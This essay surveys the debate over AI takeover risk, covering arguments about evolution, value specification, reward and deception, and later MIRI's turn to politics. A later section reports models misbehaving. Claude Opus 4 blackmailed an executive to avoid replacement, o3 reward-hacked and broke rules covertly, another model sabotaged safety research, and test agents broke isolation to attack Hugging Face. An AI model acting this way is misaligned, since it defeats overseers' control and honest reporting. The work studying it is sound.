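Christiano thought AI training was more like animal breeding than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. He expected that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would show both traits across the present range of human ability, though the breeding might still fail at some level far above that.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, went further and argued that forecasters should disregard evolution entirely. His essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest for essays on AI risk.

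Pope attributed the human leap in abilities to culture. In his account, everything an animal learns dies with it, and only its genes pass to the next generation. If a brain makes two small changes to itself every second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of twenty years, while evolution makes one. Once people could teach their children, some of this learning began to accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 was passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

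If this is right, human abilities leapt ahead because culture began to preserve some of what brains learned, which had previously been lost. AI developers already put most of their computing power directly into training one large model, so an AI would have no similar waste to recover. Pope compared fear of another such leap to fear that new cars will explode because an earlier manufacturer, run by "insane space clowns", had used landmines as hubcaps.

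Separately, he argued that the example of contraception would support Soares if people had learned what to want in the ancestral environment and then changed their behaviour in the modern one. But everyone learns from birth, so a modern person is a new training run on different data. In his view, comparing ancestral and modern people therefore shows that different upbringings produce different desires, not that a trained AI will drop its good behaviour when its circumstances change.

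*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* objected that Pope's history of evolution was misleading. Other animals also pass on some of what they learn. Young chimpanzees, for instance, learn to use tools by watching adults, so culture alone doesn't obviously explain why only humans advanced so quickly. Another reader pointed out that humans seem to have leapt ahead twice, and that Pope had explained only the first leap. The second came when farming societies pulled far ahead of other people who had just as much capacity for culture.

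Pope did not rule out a fast takeoff, since AI might speed up AI research or collect its own training data in a field like biology much faster than human scientists can. He expected these routes to be less abrupt, and existing safety methods to mostly keep working. As evidence, he listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent technical advances, and said he did not expect any of the advances to ruin any of the techniques. But the advances were things like cheaper training and better use of memory, and none of them gave an AI its first real chance to take over, which was the case that worried Yudkowsky.

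Pope's argument weakens the prediction of a sudden leap more than it weakens the worry about goals. Even if he is right about evolution, training rewards behaviour, and very different goals can produce the same behaviour. Christiano accepted this, and it is a good reason to worry. But without the evolutionary example, there is much less reason to think that training will almost always produce the wrong goal.

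### The case in 2025

In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) said it had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. It gave its full reasons in *The Problem* (2025), an essay it posted on LessWrong in August 2025. Rob Bensinger wrote most of it, and Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it. In September, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI wrote the essay independently of the book, but the two reach the same conclusion. Both attribute the danger to companies growing AI systems instead of designing them, without being able to choose what goals the systems end up with.

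By 2025 MIRI's argument no longer depended on the 2008 scenario in which programmers find a few deep insights into intelligence and their AI redesigns itself. MIRI still mentioned self-improvement, but as one of several reasons AI would not stop at human level. Another was that developers can give an AI ten times more computing power by connecting more chips, while the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain.

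MIRI had also dropped the idea that a careful team should build superintelligence first. It now said that a superintelligence would kill everyone whether a company, a democracy or a dictatorship built it. It still argued, much as before, that such an AI would take everything, including what people need to live.

The biggest addition was an argument about training. Yudkowsky's 2007 story of the burning building was about a badly worded wish. In 2025 MIRI thought developers had a more basic problem, because they had no reliable way to make a superintelligence pursue any goal they chose, however well they worded it. Developers shape today's language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. MIRI compared this to training a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns which actions bring punishment, but it doesn't come to care whether you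 live, and a cleverer tiger would realise that killing you would end the punishment.

MIRI also argued that useful AI would have to be persistent. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, yet it works around the obstacles its opponent creates. In MIRI's view, an AI that can finish a long and difficult project needs the same persistence, and it would also work around people who tried to stop it.

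It supported the claim about hidden goals with an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2024. Researchers trained a language model to follow secret instructions, and the model kept them secret while other people evaluated it. This shows that tests can miss a hidden goal. But the researchers trained the goal in deliberately, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce one.

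MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent unless governments intervened aggressively. The experts they cited in support were less certain. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had suggested a 10 percent chance within twenty years and later put the overall danger at more than 50 percent. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, gave a range from 10 to 90 percent.

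Some people in the wider debate tried to check such estimates by multiplying the probabilities of separate stages. One blogger split the case for doom into five stages, gave each a probability, and got a low number. If each stage is 90 percent likely, multiplying gives a 59 percent chance that all five happen, and at 80 percent each the result is about a third. To get above 90 percent, each stage would have to be about 98 percent likely. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". The stages are not independent, since if the first researchers fail to solve alignment, the next ones will probably fail too. This is a fair objection to the low number, but it doesn't show that doom is likely.

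Readers who shared much of MIRI's worry also found parts of the essay unproven. One agreed that AI would not stop at human level, but expected adequate alignment to be much easier than MIRI did and doubted that human-level AI would lead so quickly to superintelligence. A LessWrong commenter objected that the essay relied on a very fast takeoff without a sound argument for one. If people instead had three years to work with AIs of nearly human ability before anything clearly smarter arrived, the commenter thought, judging whether takeover was likely would be far more complicated, and MIRI had not done that analysis.

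MIRI's essay gives a partial answer. It says you can't find out whether someone will abuse great power by watching them play a board game, and that tests on an AI with no real chance of taking over have the same weakness. It also rejects plans to have unaligned AIs do the alignment research. If both points are right, three more years would help much less than the commenter hoped. But Christiano had disputed the second point in 2022, arguing that people could check much of an AI's research without trusting the AI.

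## 2022 to 2026: what language models did to the early assumptions

In the early plans for friendly AI, programmers would write a small program's goals by hand, and the program would learn about people afterwards. Companies instead built language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. A language model starts as a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of human writing. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Nobody writes its goals in code, and it learns a great deal about what people want long before it could take over.

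If you ask GPT-4 how to get your mother out of a burning building, it won't suggest blowing the building up. Forum members disagreed about whether this counted against the early arguments that AI would be dangerous.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett argued that it did in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), though his claim was narrower than many readers thought. It was about a function that people can consult, which would take a description of an outcome and report how good it is about as reliably as an ordinary person would. It was not about whether an AI knows or cares what people value. An AI that merely understands human values might not provide such a function, because it could lie or stay silent.

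MIRI called the problem of producing this function "value identification". Barnett argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard, largely because human values are complex. But GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to moral questions, and usually did what its users meant rather than what they literally typed. He therefore thought models had made substantial progress toward an adequate function, and that MIRI should consider alignment somewhat easier than it once had. He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AIs would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as people do.

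Barnett answered the objection that human-level judgement isn't good enough for a superintelligence by arguing that Yudkowsky's 2007 essay about the burning building had set no higher standard. The essay describes the missing information as all the judgements "you would make", which are already in your own brain.

A year later Barnett restated his point without relying on MIRI's terms. Around 2015, he wrote, people on LessWrong commonly imagined an AI that would be given a goal and follow it exactly, with disastrous results that its makers hadn't intended. Language models don't usually behave like this. (The older image is still popular elsewhere. *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, compares AI to creatures that grant wishes exactly as worded.)

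### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said he had stressed the complexity of human values because all of it has to get into an AI's preferences, and nobody knows how to put even something simple there. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well need bearings, but better ones shouldn't make anyone much more hopeful about building it.

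Barnett protested that he had explicitly said MIRI expected AI to understand human values. Another participant tried to restate the disagreement. In the old picture, an AI's goal had to contain a huge amount of information about what people value. With GPT-4, the goal could be a very short program that queries the model about what is good.

Bensinger, who seems to have written the reply, pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. A reader found this a bad comparison because a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and know everything the AI knows. This would make the model's advice much better, but the AI would still need a reason to follow it.

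Soares thought the hard part of specifying values was finding something that would still be good when a superintelligence pursued it as far as possible, rather than knowing what to do when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. A function can agree with people about every ordinary case and still, like the wish in the burning building, give a high score to a bad outcome that nobody has considered.

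When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said he didn't expect the next models, if trained only on pre-1990 text, to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition. He admitted that this only loosely tested the ability he had in mind. It is also a strange test of human-level judgement, since hardly any humans have come up with that idea.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith wants to control AIs' motives and options well enough for people to use the AIs' work safely. If that is possible, nobody needs to start by finding a goal that would remain good however far a superintelligence pursued it.

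The participants also argued about why it should be harder to train an AI to care about something than to know about it. A comment, apparently by Bensinger, made much the same point as *AGI Ruin*, that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. Suppose an AI's makers want it to fill the universe with diamonds, but it wants to calculate digits of pi. If it decides that making diamonds will help it calculate more digits later, it will do just as well in training as an AI that wants diamonds.

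A forum member called 1a3orn replied that developers decide what training punishes. If half the examples reward good behaviour, training penalises bad preferences as much as false beliefs. If an AI learns never to lie, even to Nazis, developers can correct it with further examples. This is a good answer when the wrong preference shows up in behaviour. It doesn't help with the AI that makes diamonds for the sake of pi, because trainers see nothing to correct in what that AI does.

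Yudkowsky considered the success of deep learning "a huge update against alignment success", because neural networks are so opaque. He thought language models helped slightly, since an AI that thinks in English might be easier to follow. But he wanted a superintelligence to care about things like accepting correction and having little impact on the world, and he said these values weren't in the training data because humans don't have them. One reader replied that people write about them all the time, so a model can learn the concepts. This doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because a model can learn a concept without holding the value.

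### What the early texts support

The old texts clearly support MIRI on whether a superintelligence would understand people. The 2001 and 2004 designs for friendly AI relied on that understanding. In a research agenda that Barnett quotes, MIRI also warns that an AI that can work out its makers' intentions won't necessarily adopt them. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an older LessWrong thread, someone explains that an AI programmed to make people happy might put them all on a dopamine drip, knowing that its programmers hadn't wanted this.

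But Barnett is right that MIRI also expected specification to be hard. The same agenda calls writing out people's full intentions "implausible if not impossible" and expresses hope that an AI could learn them instead. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". An Arbital page went further, suggesting that a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value would probably solve the whole value identification problem for a superintelligence.

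In the abstract of his 2016 talk *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky asked whether someone who could formally specify a powerful agent's preferences could get it to safely move one strawberry onto a plate. The question assumes that the agent will want what the programmers specify, so the problem is what to specify. In a 2017 talk, Soares called the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. His first explanation for the flood was that Mickey's instruction had left out other things Mickey cared about.

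In the 2023 discussion, Bensinger apparently defended the cauldron example by saying it was meant to show how hard it is to define even a small task so that an agent can pursue it to the limit without doing serious damage. He said it had nothing to do with a poor grasp of English. He acknowledged the objection that developers already train AIs to do small tasks without flooding anything, and said MIRI might answer that this approach will fail once AIs make plans that people can't supervise.

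The dispute goes back to at least 2006. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter on AI and global risk, used a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard as an example of technical failure. Hibbard wanted to reward an AI for human happiness, and Yudkowsky thought it might fill the world with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular kind of neural network. He described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. In a related message, he argued that an AI intelligent enough to shape the world would also know that smiley faces are poor examples of happiness. That argument concerns what the AI would know and leaves open what its training would make it want.

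The burning-building essay is harder to assign to a side. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying the essay was about the complexity of human values and that its central example wasn't literally about AI. The note is accurate, but most of the essay is about how hard it is to write a safe wish, and one LessWrong reviewer found it implausible to deny that the essay was a parable about AI.

Language models did disprove the early assumption that people would have no AI to ask about human values until they had built a superintelligence. In 2013 Bensinger had argued that programmers must write an AI's goals while they still understand human values poorly, and that they can't ask the finished superintelligence what they should have written. He later conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to have such good language skills so early, and that this had changed some of their thinking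 about AI.

The more of the problem someone attributed to specification, the more hopeful this should make them. Soares attributed less than 20 percent of it to specification, so he could accept nearly everything Barnett said on the subject and remain very pessimistic. Someone who had become worried mainly because an AI might take its instructions too literally should have changed their mind much more.

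### Is a language model an agent?

The early argument that AI would take over assumed that the AI would be an agent. In *Simulators* (September 2022), the pseudonymous forum writer janus argued that "agent" was a poor description of a model like GPT-3. The model learns to continue any text plausibly, so it can write as a physicist, a murderer or a helpful assistant. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters it writes as "simulacra", and compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern people without sharing their aims.

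On this view, asking what GPT-3 wants is like asking what physics wants, though the characters it simulates may want things. Janus proposed a new version of the orthogonality thesis, in which a system trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and the model's power limits how competent those agents are. A model with no goal of its own could therefore still produce a dangerous character.

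Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who later joined Google DeepMind, seems to have written a comment under Barnett's post questioning another use of the same idea, the common claim that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them. He asked how people could know this when nobody could read a model's motives from its internal workings. The same objection applies to anyone who is sure that a well-behaved model has good motives.

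*Simulators* applies better to models trained only to predict text than to those also rewarded for completing tasks. In 2024, AI companies began relying much more on such rewards, especially for mathematics and programming.

### Turner on reward and takeover

People on the forums had often assumed that an AI trained with rewards would want reward, and might seize control of whatever supplies it. Turner disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In reinforcement learning, a reward changes the network to make the computations that led to it more likely to recur, and the network need not represent the reward at all.

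Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever the robot was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns about the button, it may understand that pressing it would change its network. But its training has only strengthened thoughts about rubbish, so it has no obvious reason to want the button pressed.

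This weakens the story of an AI that takes over the world to protect its reward, but it doesn't make the AI safe. The robot could have learned another unwanted goal, and a robot that happened to press the button while learning might come to seek the button. Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into a wider theory, called shard theory, which tries to explain how people acquire values and how developers might guide a similar process in AI. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* takes the same approach, argues that human values form in a fairly simple way, and puts the chance of doom at about 5 percent.

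In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner attacked the "counting argument" that training will probably produce a deceptive AI. The argument holds that many possible goals would lead an AI to behave well in training to gain power later, while few goals are the ones its makers intended. Drawing on work by Nora Belrose and Pope, Turner objected that the same reasoning would also prove that neural networks can't learn.

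A network that has learned the answers to 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions could answer the other 100 in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. Only one of these gets every answer right, and nearly all the rest get about half right. If training picked among them at random, the network would do no better than guessing. Real networks often do much better because training favours some patterns over others.

Anyone who uses the counting argument has to show that training favours deceptive goals. Evan Hubinger offered a more careful version of the argument in the discussion of Barnett's post. He thought training tends to find the simplest goal that produces good results, given what the model already knows. As a model learns more about the world, human values become easier for it to represent, but so does everything else. The outcome therefore depends on whether human values become easier to represent relative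 to goals that would make the model deceive people. He thought the success of language models suggested that predicting text might be an easy goal to learn, but he wasn't sure it was easier than a deceptive one.

Turner mainly wanted to rebut the claim that models would start scheming even if nobody trained them to achieve goals. He was more worried about systems trained to act on their own.

### Byrnes and a different kind of AI

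Steven Byrnes accepted much of the optimists' description of language models but still defended a view close to Yudkowsky's early one. In the two-part *Foom & Doom* (2025), he predicted that superintelligence would come from a kind of AI not yet invented, which would learn more like a human brain. The brain shows that such a method exists, since people invented language and science without copying them from an older civilisation. He thought a small team might find the method and reach superintelligence very quickly, with surprisingly little computing power. Unlike Yudkowsky in 2008, he didn't think this required recursive self-improvement.

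Byrnes begins his case for danger with the odd way language models turn predictions of people directly into imitation. A model that learns to predict what a person would write next can then write it. Brains don't work this way. You can predict exactly what a rude colleague will say without feeling any urge to say it yourself, and you imitate people only when you have some reason to. He thinks language models behave fairly decently largely because they copy human behaviour, and that a brain-like AI would lack this advantage.

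Such an AI would instead learn what to want from a reward function that its programmers wrote, and would plan ways to get it. If the function leaves something out, the AI has no human habits to fill the gap. The literal genie and the AI that treats people as obstacles would then be dangers again. Human children also learn from rewards, and most come to care about others, but Byrnes thinks this depends on innate social drives that nobody knows how to program.

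If he is right, the good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence of how the systems that matter most will behave. His argument depends on a forecast that is hard to check before the new method arrives, and each year that language models keep improving makes it less likely that they will be overtaken. But his distinction also applies to language models themselves, because their copying of people should reassure us less as more of their ability comes from rewards instead.

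### Cheating, deception and the Hugging Face attack

By 2025, people could draw on evidence from capable models acting as agents. The magazine article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) reported that people who feared takeover had more evidence to discuss than before, and that the evidence was more concerning.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1 percent at another, larger set. When METR described the cheating to o3 and asked whether it matched what the user wanted, the model answered no all ten times.

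This is the best evidence so far that a model can know what people want without caring about it. Because o3 could say what was wrong with its own behaviour, its reward hacking can't be explained as a failure to understand the task, as it could be with simpler programs. The result is evidence against the assumption that a model that understood people's intentions would follow them. It isn't evidence of a secret plan, though, and the difference between the two sets of tasks suggests that the problem depends heavily on the situation.

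In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in fictional offices. In a scenario where it was about to be replaced, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 percent of runs. MIRI's supporters could cite this as instrumental convergence, since nobody had told the model to protect itself. But the researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to achieve its goal, so the figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. A follower of janus might add that the scenario resembles a thriller and that the model was playing the part such a story calls for.

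Another Anthropic paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), found that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage safety research in 12 percent of trials. When its instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving in other ways. This fits the idea that models learn characters from human writing, in which people who cheat tend to be dishonest elsewhere. It is encouraging that such a small change helped so much, although the wider misbehaviour had appeared without anyone intending it.

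OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, reported in September 2025 that extra training had cut the o3 model's rate of covert rule-breaking from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Christiano had argued that researchers could study deception in weaker systems and find remedies, and this result looks like an example. But part of the improvement came from the models sometimes recognising that they were being tested. Yudkowsky had warned that training against visible bad behaviour could also teach a system when to hide it.

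In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a target outside the laboratory. During a test of their hacking ability, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. According to METR's independent investigation, published that August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

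The incident is hard to reconcile with the hope that agents would stay within their task because they understand what people want. It also looks much like the persistence MIRI had predicted, with agents treating a boundary as one more obstacle. Turner claimed only that AIs won't automatically seek reward in his 2022 essay, so the agents' interest in the scoring doesn't refute him, but it makes the older worry about reward-seeking seem less far-fetched. But METR's account describes agents trying to do well on a test, and nothing in it suggests they wanted lasting control over anything. People also found out what the agents had done and could respond, as those who expect a gradual takeoff would have hoped.

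In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, one long-time LessWrong reader described how the incident had affected them. They had found Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* intellectually convincing in 2022, but the danger hadn't felt real. They later came to favor more moderate worries, such as job losses and mass surveillance, and had a low opinion of MIRI's 2025 book. The attack made the danger feel real to them for the first time.

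## 2022 to 2024: from avoiding politics to asking governments to stop

Until 2023, the people most worried about AI takeover made almost no public effort to stop anyone from building such an AI. Few people had taken up Wei Dai's early call for delay. MIRI had put research ahead of outreach since 2013, and since 2018 it had kept most of that research private. Its remaining outreach was mostly to technical people who might join the research. MIRI turned to politics more than two years after its main project failed in 2020.

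### Why they left the AI companies alone

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace listed the reasons people had given her for not trying to slow AI down, then argued against them. Many thought politics was hopeless. Steven Byrnes, whom she quotes, expected a campaign for regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought it would also lead AI researchers to see safety people as enemies and Luddites. Others expected governments to write bad rules, since nobody yet understood the systems the rules were meant to control.

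Publicity could also attract more people to build superintelligence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that worked quietly for fear of accidentally starting a race to build it, and says this fear wasn't paranoid. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide audience and also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

A more technical worry was about "overhang", meaning computing power that piles up while nobody is allowed to use it. Suppose the computing power that a given budget buys doubles every two years, and governments forbid larger training runs for six years. When the ban ends, a company can train a model with eight times as much computing power for the same money. AI might then improve in one jump, without intermediate systems for people to learn from. This worry applies much less to a ban that also covers chips than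 to a pause on training that leaves chip factories running.

But the community's friendly ties to the AI companies best explain its politeness. Scott Alexander opened his August 2022 essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* by imagining oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties. He thought AI safety worked this way. People worried about safety had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and rationalists and effective altruists had supplied most of the $580 million that Anthropic had recently raised.

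Alexander considered what would happen if the community tried to shame AI companies, as climate activists shame oil companies. He thought the campaign would most hurt the companies most responsive to public pressure, which were the three that took safety seriously. If they slowed down, companies like Facebook would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He had made up the dates, and admitted that a delay from 2030 to 2060 might allow enough alignment research to change the answer.

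He also thought a campaign would sacrifice real benefits. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Academic AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, but a campaign might make them see the community the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He called the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

This argument depends on whether a careful company could use its lead to align AI. If OpenAI reached superintelligence first with an imperfect but working alignment method, a four-year delay would not justify letting Facebook win, but it would hardly matter who won if nobody had a working method. Alexander made a similar point in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He explained that people worried about AI talk of a race because careful companies might need to align AI before careless ones build it, but he called the matter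 academic for now because nobody knew how to align it.

Forum members cited Alexander as an authority against slowing AI, which annoyed him. In September 2022 he said he had meant the essay as an overview of different opinions, and in March 2023 he asked people to stop citing it this way because he wasn't against slowing AI.

Yudkowsky held a harsher version of the same view. On August 4, 2022, four days before Alexander's essay, he wrote on Twitter that worry about the companies' reaction was his main reason for not publicly connecting them with human extinction, and for telling others not to. He expected the public to be "toothless" against the people in charge. The fear also affected ordinary members. In *What just happened?*, one member describes rereading an old forum post and finding that they had strongly downvoted it, apparently out of fear that the alignment community would alienate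 OpenAI.

### Grace's reply

Grace's main complaint was about double standards. In her caricature of the previous fifteen years, some people spend that time trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, then give up. When somebody suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, they reply that it would be delusional to think they could coordinate that many people.

She tentatively guessed that slowing AI was right, but she mostly wanted people to think about the question as hard as they had thought about alignment. She used "slowing AI" to mean anything from cutting its funding to halting particular kinds of work until researchers could show that work was safe.

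As evidence that restraint is possible, she listed valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. In the 1970s the biologists who first combined DNA from different species agreed to a moratorium on their own work, and then to rules that prohibited some experiments. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A for about thirty years, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursued gene editing of human embryos, although it might make a country more competitive, and China imprisoned the man who edited embryos there.

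The list shows that people don't always build whatever is profitable. It is weaker evidence about AI, because few of these technologies seemed likely to bring their owners as much money and military power as AI does. Grace herself presented the list as guesswork. One forum member pointed out that governments restrained genetically modified crops while the crops were still new, so there was little to lose, whereas fossil fuels are hard to give up because the whole economy runs on them. If that difference is what matters, AI will get harder to restrain as businesses come to depend on it more.

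Grace then examined the claim that slowing down means losing an arms race. She imagined a game where two players each choose whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In an ordinary arms race, building is better whatever the other player does. She then added a chance that building by either player would destroy everything, in which case both would lose ten units. The table gives a player's expected result.

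| | No chance of doom | 50% chance | Certain doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

At a 50 percent chance of doom, your best choice is to do whatever your rival does. If your rival holds back, you get 0 for holding back and −1 for building. If your rival builds, you get −10 for holding back and −6 for building. So two players who would race each other despite the risk would also both be content to stop, if each could trust the other to do the same.

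Her payoffs imply two thresholds that she doesn't calculate. Whatever the rival does, a player should build if the chance of doom is below 45 percent and hold back if it is above 90 percent. She made up the payoffs, and changing them can change the result. If the loss from extinction is 100 instead of 10, a player whose rival holds back should also hold back at any risk above about 8 percent. But a player whose rival is going to build anyway should still build until the risk passes 90 percent, since holding back alone saves nobody. In this game, making extinction worse gives the players a stronger reason to make an agreement, but it doesn't help them if they can't check that the other side is keeping it.

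Grace also built a more complicated model, in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and some of its safety work also helps the other player. She chose numbers that seem to favour racing. Unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and the rival is slightly more likely to do something terrible if it wins. The other player still does best by putting all its effort into safety, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival, and that is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe AI. Grace thought her models were probably not very good, but better than the intuition that one has to race.

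She answered the other objections more briefly. She argued that even ignorant regulators could write rules good enough to slow AI development, if that was the only aim, because people obstruct complicated projects by accident all the time. A delay of a couple of years could be very valuable, since public opinion and relations between countries can change quickly. She also thought people could be convinced, because she had never had trouble discussing the danger with strangers, and a makeup artist had ranted to her about it at length.

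Grace objected most strongly to people calling criticism of the companies "defecting". Many AI researchers also thought their work was dangerous, and in a survey the median researcher gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that it would destroy humanity, so a campaign for caution might be in their interest too. If researchers would punish safety people for asking for caution, she thought people should call that a risk of punishment and stop describing the request as a betrayal.

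### What readers said against it

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thought slowing AI would make takeover easier for a later misaligned system, because chips and algorithms would have improved in the meantime. He also expected rules to slow AI to cover companies that talked openly about building general AI but miss those that laughed at the idea, since they could say they were only building powerful tools. He preferred to spend his limited effort on alignment techniques.

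Another forum member argued that if a few worried researchers resign, others will replace them with almost no delay. Regulation would avoid this problem by slowing everyone, but the commenter thought good enough regulation was even harder to get than alignment.

A reader of Alexander's essay objected on behalf of people alive today. About 60 million people die every year, most of them from diseases of old age that a superintelligence might cure. The reader expected to die of such a disease between 2060 and 2080 if AI developed slowly, and thought an AI disaster a few decades earlier would be worse, but not ten times worse. The reader admitted that this argument gives very little weight to people not yet born. Someone who counts them will accept a long delay for even a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

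AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, questions whether anyone has to choose between stopping AI development and progress. It compares the position it favors to that of environmentalists who work on alternative energy. People who hold this position could pursue longer lives, abundant energy and space travel directly, and reject the idea that somebody must build general AI first.

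One writer who had felt drawn to slowing AI raised a different doubt after watching other people adopt the idea. The writer thought most of the arguments that caught on would apply equally well to many perfectly safe technologies. The same complaint could be made about Grace's remark that bad rules slow things down just as well as good ones.

### ChatGPT, the pause letter and *Time*

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, three weeks before Grace published her essay. She had already been arguing about the subject for many months, so the essay wasn't a reaction to the release. But ChatGPT gave the idea a much larger audience and weakened the case for staying friendly with AI companies.

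That case assumed that the race would stay calm if careful companies led it. In early 2023, a commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* pointed out that the leading companies all had a safety mission, and that ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into AI from people who would otherwise have ignored it. A Chinese professor had just told a Communist Party conference that China must go all in to beat the United States. The commenter concluded that the safety community had created the race, and another commenter thought effective altruists should give up their close ties to the industry. *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* had appeared in 2022. A year later, its author said people had dismissed the idea for some good reasons and many that now looked "pretty dumb".

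On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose the pause if the laboratories didn't agree to it quickly. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because, as he wrote in *Time* magazine a week later, he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wanted a cap on the computing power anyone could use to train a system, to be lowered as algorithms improved. The cap addressed his own warning in *AGI Ruin* that better chips and algorithms would defeat a simple agreement among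 the big companies to hold back.

Most of the argument on the forums was about how Yudkowsky proposed to enforce a ban on large training runs. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such runs. Critics took this as a call for violence. His defenders answered that he was describing a treaty between governments, and that any law governments mean to enforce has force behind it. Yudkowsky added several clarifications to the copy on LessWrong and said he was not asking individuals to attack anyone.

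The defenders were right about what he wrote, but it is harder to say whether he was wise to write it. Alexander had warned the year before that violent or illegal acts were the quickest way to lose all support, and Grace had complained that people who heard "slow down AI" thought of sabotage and terrorism and considered the idea no further. An airstrike under a treaty is neither sabotage nor terrorism, but a hurried reader could easily miss the difference. On the other hand, a proposal for a worldwide ban that never mentions enforcement leaves out its greatest drawback.

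People also disagreed about whether preventing a large training run was worth risking nuclear war. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so someone who thinks the next large training run will almost certainly kill everyone can reasonably prefer the risk of war. Someone who puts the danger at 5 percent would need to know how much an airstrike reduces it and how likely the other country is to retaliate. Yudkowsky's critics could therefore reject his conclusion without objecting to force in general, if they were less certain that AI would kill everyone.

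### MIRI's new priorities

According to MIRI, the article was the most visited page on *Time*'s site for a week. In May 2023 the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That autumn Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a forum in the US Senate, which Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI had not expected anything like this at the start of the year.

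In January 2024 Bourgon announced the strategy that MIRI had adopted during 2023. It had three objectives:

1. **Policy.** Make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, until people understand it far better and can keep it away from careless or malicious users.
2. **Communications.** Explain MIRI's view to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy objective.
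3. **Research.** Continue some alignment research, and add research that helps with the other two.

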